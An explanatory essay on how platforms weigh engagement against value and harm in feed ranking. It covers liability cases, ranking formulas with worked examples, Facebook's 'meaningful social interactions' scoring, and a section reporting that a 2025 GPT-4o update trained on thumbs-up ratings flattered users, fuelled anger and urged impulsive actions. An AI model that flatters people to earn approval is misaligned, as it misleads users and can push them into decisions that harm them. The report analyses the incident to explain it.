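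Payments under a settlement also depend little on what a company recommends afterwards. Anadolu reports that Meta's settlement totals $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is guaranteed. The rest depends on whether other large platforms adopt similar protections and meet related payment conditions, not on any measure of teenagers' health. Legal expenses of roughly $10 billion linked to the settlement helped reduce Meta's operating income by 37% in the third quarter, to $13 billion. Executives therefore have good reason to fear the next case, but an engineer still can't tell from the settlement whether the angry political clip should rank above the explainer.

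*Anderson* comes closer to supplying a usable signal. The case concerns one type of video and one child, and the plaintiff alleges that TikTok knew about the challenge and still recommended it to minors. If a jury found TikTok liable, every video platform would learn something about how to rank dangerous challenges for ten-year-olds. Such cases need an identifiable item, a severe injury and a short causal chain between them. A girl who slowly comes to hate her body over 5,000 videos would struggle to meet these requirements because she can't identify a single video as the cause.

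Liability may also discourage companies from measuring harm. To estimate the $1.20, a platform would have to record that a video was dangerous and that a viewer was probably ill. If it showed her the video anyway, that prediction would be strong evidence against it. Kaley's lawyers used internal Meta documents at trial, and the jury found that both companies had known of the danger. A cautious executive might respond by fixing the design or by ending the research. Prodigy faced a version of this problem in 1995. European platforms have less freedom to avoid measuring harm, because the Digital Services Act requires the assessment. For countries outside the United States, KGI recommends that platforms measure the aggregate harm that recommendations do to at-risk groups and publish the results.

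### Fear of lawsuits and lawful speech

Many defenders of free expression think that liability would make feeds worse. *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), published on the technology and law blog Techdirt, argues that courts cannot separate design from content. It reasons that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations if every video showed paint drying, so the harm must come from the content. It adds that if courts call every way of presenting posts a design choice, Section 230 protects almost nothing, for a small forum as much as for Meta.

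The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that supported the companies in the Buffalo case, argued that liability for recommendations could lead platforms to censor controversial or politically sensitive discussions, according to WXXI News. The incentives make this plausible. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a woman's frank account of recovering from anorexia is worth $2 to a typical viewer, earns the platform one cent and carries two cents of legal risk. The platform bears the risk but gets almost none of the benefit, so it would stop recommending it even though the benefit is a hundred times the risk. A crude filter for eating disorders might hide her account along with videos that encourage starvation.

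Legal costs add to the pressure on platforms even when they win. Cope (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services big and small will now have to fight long and costly suits before Section 230 ends the suits. Meta can afford to do this, but a volunteer-run forum for people with eating disorders probably can't, and might close after one letter from a lawyer.

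Plaintiffs reply that they are not asking anyone to remove speech. The Buffalo families said their claims were about defective products, and the dissenting judges would have let them try to prove it. Most of the terms in Meta's settlement support this reply, since a platform can silence notifications during school without hiding any posts. The paint-drying example also doesn't rule out design as a cause of harm. A slot machine that never paid out would not hook anyone either, but its designer can still be responsible for how fast it plays. If the same videos did less damage with a pause after every tenth one, the missing pause would be one cause of the damage, along with the videos.

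That reply works for autoplay and notifications because a court can imagine changing them while every post stays the same. It works much less well for ranking, because a different ranking shows people different posts. A jury that calls a ranking defective has nearly always decided that the platform should have shown some posts less. Supporters of liability can say that people could still find those posts by searching, as a remark by the Third Circuit implies. Not recommending a choking video to a ten-year-old seems a small loss, but the woman who wrote about her recovery could lose most of her readers if the platform never recommended her writing.

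Courts could reduce the risk to lawful speech by holding platforms liable only when they had specific evidence that a type of item was likely to cause serious physical harm to a type of viewer and recommended it to such a viewer anyway. The allegations against TikTok in *Anderson* might meet that standard, while a vague complaint that a feed was upsetting would not. But a rule based on what platforms knew would give them more reason to avoid looking for evidence of harm, so it would have to come with a duty to investigate.

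## Combining judgements of value with predicted engagement

A platform that has survey predictions, quality scores and estimates of harm still has to decide how much weight to give each relative to predicted engagement. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues describe three stages at which companies do this. Companies can train the ranking model on a measure of value as well as engagement. They can add, remove or reorder items when they serve the feed. When they decide which new versions to launch, they can also favour those that improve the measure.

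### Five methods and their formulas

In the table, E is an item's engagement score, s is the predicted probability that the viewer would call the item worth her time, and h is the predicted probability that it would harm her. ΔV and ΔE are the changes in value and engagement that a new version causes in a test. The company chooses the other numbers.

| Method | Formula | Trade-off it implies |
|---|---|---|
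| Added term | score = E + w × s | Enough engagement can make up for any lack of value, at a fixed rate |
| Demotion factor | score = d × E, with d between 0 and 1 | The penalty grows with the item's engagement score |
| Hard constraint | Highest total E for which the average s is at least c | Value comes first until the average reaches c, and then stops counting |
| Filter before ranking | Rank by E, but only items with h below t | No engagement can justify a risk of t or more, and smaller risks don't count |
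| Launch test | Release if ΔV > 0 and ΔE > −m | The company will give up less than m of engagement for any gain in value |

The angry political clip (A) had an engagement score of 0.85 and the explainer (B) had 0.48. Suppose a survey model predicts "worth your time" answers of 0.30 for the clip and 0.70 for the explainer. With an added term, the scores become

Post A: 0.85 + 0.30w

Post B: 0.48 + 0.70w

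B overtakes A once w exceeds 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or 0.925. In this example a like has a weight of 1 and a comment 5, so a certain "yes" to the survey would have to count for almost as much as a like. The weight must be larger when survey predictions are weak, as they often are in practice. A model with little information about a viewer's opinion will predict something near the average for both posts. If it predicted 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B, the weight would have to exceed 9.25, and a weight that large would also magnify the model's mistakes.

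Halving the clip's score would also put the explainer first, but a demotion factor works only if scores stay within a known range. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports from leaked documents that the average Facebook post scored a few hundred. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so even half their score was enough to put them at the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Multiplication also backfires on negative scores, which can occur on a platform that subtracts points for predicted reports. For example, halving a score of −0.10 raises it to −0.05.

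A constraint can produce a mixture of posts where an added term can't. Suppose a feed has ten places, and many posts have the same scores as A or B. With a survey weight below 0.925, all ten places go to posts like A, and with a higher weight they all go to posts like B. If the company instead requires an average survey prediction of at least 0.5, the feed will contain five of each. Its total engagement score will be 6.65, compared with 8.5 for ten posts like A. Replacing a post like A with one like B still lowers the engagement score by 0.37 and raises the survey prediction by 0.40, so the ratio is 0.925 as before. But the company now sets the average, and the ratio depends on the available posts. For a user with few good posts to choose from, meeting the same average could reduce engagement much more.

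A filter suits risks that a company refuses to trade for engagement. With a limit of 0.01, it would remove the clip for a viewer whose probability of harm was 0.02 but show it without penalty to one whose probability was 0.009. The predictions therefore have to be accurate near the limit.

The launch test applies to the whole formula, not to single posts. If a company sets m at zero, it will accept a change that improves value only if the change does not reduce engagement.

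### The same clip for two viewers

Now leave out the survey term and subtract expected harm:

score = E − (cost of the harm × h)

Suppose the clip shows a street attack that could give some viewers a panic attack, and the explainer carries no such risk. We score the harm of a panic attack as 20 and set its probability at 0.001 for a typical viewer and 0.02 for a vulnerable one.

Post A, typical viewer: 0.85 − (20 × 0.001) = 0.83

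Post A, vulnerable viewer: 0.85 − (20 × 0.02) = 0.45

The typical viewer still sees the clip first. The vulnerable viewer sees the explainer first, because its score is 0.48.

A penalty of 20 means one panic attack offsets 20 likes or four comments. Many people would find that far too low, but writing the number down at least gives them something to dispute. The company could ask clinicians for a figure or use the damages it expects to pay in court, though expected damages would leave out most harm that never reaches a court.

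Even if the platform could identify every vulnerable viewer, most of the harm might remain. Suppose 10,000 vulnerable people and a million typical ones would otherwise watch the clip. Ranking it lower for the vulnerable group would prevent up to 200 panic attacks, but the typical viewers would still have about 1,000. The penalty would have to exceed 370 to put the explainer first for typical viewers too.

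The platform also has to predict who is vulnerable. Suppose 1% of users are, and a classifier flags 90% of them along with 5% of everyone else. Only about 15% of the people it flags are vulnerable, so the average probability of harm in the flagged group is about 0.004. If harm has a weight of 20, the clip scores 0.77 for these viewers and stays in first place, so flagging them protects nobody. If the weight is 100, the clip falls to 0.46 and the explainer comes first. A platform with a poor classifier can therefore protect vulnerable people only by giving harm a very large weight, which will also change the feeds of many people who were in no danger.

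Such a classifier would give the platform a record of suspected trauma or illness for nearly 6% of its users, and most of those records would be wrong. Hackers could steal these records, a court could demand them, and an advertising team could use them for its own purposes.

The platform could avoid the inference by letting people say what they don't want to see, though many who need this option won't use it. It could also rank the clip lower for everyone. Typical viewers would then miss a post they were likely to engage with, but judging by their predicted survey answers, they would find the explainer more worth their time.

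### Learning what each action says about value

So far the company has chosen every weight. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, estimate from data how strongly each action suggests that a user valued an item. Their method comes from the social sciences, where researchers use it to measure things they can't observe directly, such as quality of life. Value becomes a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user valued the item and 0 if she didn't. The quantity they want is

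P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the item)

or the probability that she valued the item, given all her behaviour. A platform could then train its ranking model to predict this quantity instead of a weighted sum of actions.

Behaviour logs alone can't give the probability that a user values an item, because they don't show which clicks came from satisfied people. The researchers therefore choose one action, called the anchor, and assume what it means. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who presses it values the item.

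A simplified example with invented figures shows how the anchor helps interpret other actions. Suppose 2% of the people who don't value a notification press "See less often". If 0.1% of the people who retweet the post press it, then about 5% of retweeters did not value the notification, since 0.1 is 5% of 2, and the other 95% did. If 0.8% of the people who click on the notification press the button, then 40% of them did not value it and 60% did. A retweet is therefore better evidence of value than a click, and the size of the difference is calculated rather than guessed.

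The calculation fails if an action makes people more likely to press the button. People often have to open a notification to find out whether they want it. If 4% of dissatisfied clickers press the button, rather than 2%, then the same 0.8% rate among all clickers means that only 20% of them were dissatisfied. The researchers ran into this problem on Twitter. They represent such dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. Without a link from clicking and opening to the button, their model gave a clicked notification a 0.316 probability of being valued, below the 0.5 they had assumed before seeing any behaviour. With the link, the probability was 0.652.

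They fitted the model to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. Watching a video raised the probability of value to 0.772, following a link to 0.836, replying to 0.932 and staying on a tweet for more than 12 seconds to 0.948. The probability also depended on combinations of actions. It was 0.906 when people opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, but only 0.641 when they clicked on the notification inside the app and then stayed a long time, presumably because they were already there. A simple weighted sum gives time in the app the same weight in both cases.

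These figures rest on strong assumptions. The researchers estimated how behaviour differs between valued and unvalued notifications by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that none of the random ones had value and that half of the chosen ones did. They warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may produce more clicks without producing more value, in which case the new measure would share some of the old one's bias.

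The evidence that the model measures value is also limited. Milli and colleagues mainly checked whether its results looked sensible, for example whether a retweet counted for more than a click. They had revised the network after an earlier version gave implausible results, so the sensible results are weaker evidence than they seem. They recommend comparing the measure with survey answers and checking whether more users complain or leave when a platform ranks by it.

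The figure for replies is high, and the model doesn't distinguish angry replies from friendly ones, so it would count the user who wrote a furious reply to the clip as very likely to have valued it, even if they didn't. Choosing an anchor is also a judgement about what value means. The researchers rejected the "favourite" button, for example, because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. The method also doesn't specify how to weigh value to the viewer against harm to other people.

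### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that people would want to discuss with their friends. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Mark Zuckerberg justified the change on grounds of well-being, citing research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting with others. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. According to internal documents, the company was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017.

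Facebook couldn't observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it used a points system. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Ignoring the multipliers, a friend's wedding photograph with 40 likes and two significant comments would earn 100 points. An article with 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 15 long, furious comments would earn 560.

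According to CBS News, people who commented to express dissatisfaction did not know that the algorithm counted their comments as meaningful engagement and would show them similar posts. Merrill and Oremus report that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press the angry reaction to show they disliked something, although this had the same effect.

The change largely worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell as expected, the decline in comments slowed, and daily use mostly rose in tests that August. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But many users surveyed by Facebook's data scientists that summer thought the quality of their feeds had fallen.

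BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that a divisive list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. A Polish political party estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase negative posts from half of its output to 80%. Both depended on Facebook for their audience and so had reason to complain. But Facebook's researchers found independently that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula favoured heavily. Nieman Lab describes outside data showing that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent about 14 months after the change, but notes that they might have risen regardless of the algorithm.

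The points were a poor proxy from the start because a furious comment earned as many as a kind one. They became a worse proxy once publishers and political parties learned what earned them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people have a reason to raise it.

Facebook then used the same measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI), to judge fixes. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics, after early tests showed that this change reduced false content. When a team proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but according to the team leader's memo he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This amounts to setting m close to zero in the launch formula above, with the faulty measure as E.

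At least one fix to a ranking system did not reduce engagement. Facebook counted every reaction emoji as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, more than a year after staff had proposed lowering the weight of the angry reaction, it set that weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

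### Thumbs-up ratings and flattery in ChatGPT

Signals that record approval more directly can also mislead. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by having a model write answers and scoring them with several reward signals, whose weights influence the model's behaviour much as the weights in a value function influence a feed. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

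OpenAI's early assessment is that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A signal can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 for predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total score once the weight on approval exceeds about 0.67. The update combined several changes, including one to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, so the ratings were probably one cause among several.

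The problem got through testing because OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the model because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision. The user tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they favoured a model trained to earn such ratings.

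In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Unlike a click, a thumbs-up is a judgement, but the user makes it before she knows how the advice will turn out. If the model encourages her to leave her job, she may approve of the answer that evening and regret following it three months later.

### Why two-week tests reject slow benefits

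Launch tests have the same weakness, since they usually last only a week or two. In an invented example, a quality term cuts use by 0.5% as soon as tempting posts disappear, then raises it by 0.05 percentage points a week as people come to trust the feed more. After two weeks, use is still down by 0.4%, so the team rejects the term. Use would have recovered after ten weeks and been up by 0.8% after six months. The long Facebook and YouTube experiments on poor-quality content followed this pattern.

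The bias adds up over many tests. A team that tries 100 changes and keeps those that look good after two weeks will tend to collect changes with early benefits and delayed harms, even if nobody intends this. A long holdout can show the combined effect but not which changes caused it.

Some effects may be too slow for any ordinary test to detect. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee argued that ranking changes what friendship on Facebook means. Since a ranked feed hides the dull posts of distant acquaintances, people can accept them as friends with almost no downside, and may then share fewer personal things. A short test would detect that people use an unranked feed less, but not a change in friendship that took years. Colleagues disputed the argument, and it remains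 a hypothesis.

Longer tests are the obvious remedy, but a company can run only a few, so teams look for short-term measures that predict long-term use. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought that actions taking more time, effort or intention, such as writing a long comment, saving a post or following its author, were generally better for retention. Facebook's points system similarly rewarded effort. Daily use mostly rose, but many users said their feeds had got worse. A measure that predicts retention well can therefore favour a feed that people like less.

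Asking people later would address this more directly. Some platforms survey users about their previous session when they next open the app. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of a month's recommendations and asking, after some reflection, how well it matched their goals. The answers wouldn't show which posts were responsible, so a platform would need to give randomly chosen groups different rankings and compare their answers. It could also report results separately for groups that may respond differently. Several platforms at the workshop often saw large differences between countries, between age groups, and between heavy and light users, though others thought such differences were rare.

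OpenAI's main remedy is to give human judgement more power. It has committed to blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception or a poor personality, even when user tests look good and nobody can measure the fault exactly. This could catch problems that no metric covers, but it also gives a few testers' tastes more influence, and outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps its promise.

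When a short test is inconclusive about the long run, a platform could also launch a quality term provisionally if it had good independent evidence that the term improved the feed. It would then remove the term only if a longer test went badly. In the example above, the team would accept the 0.4% loss at week two and see use return to its old level by week ten.
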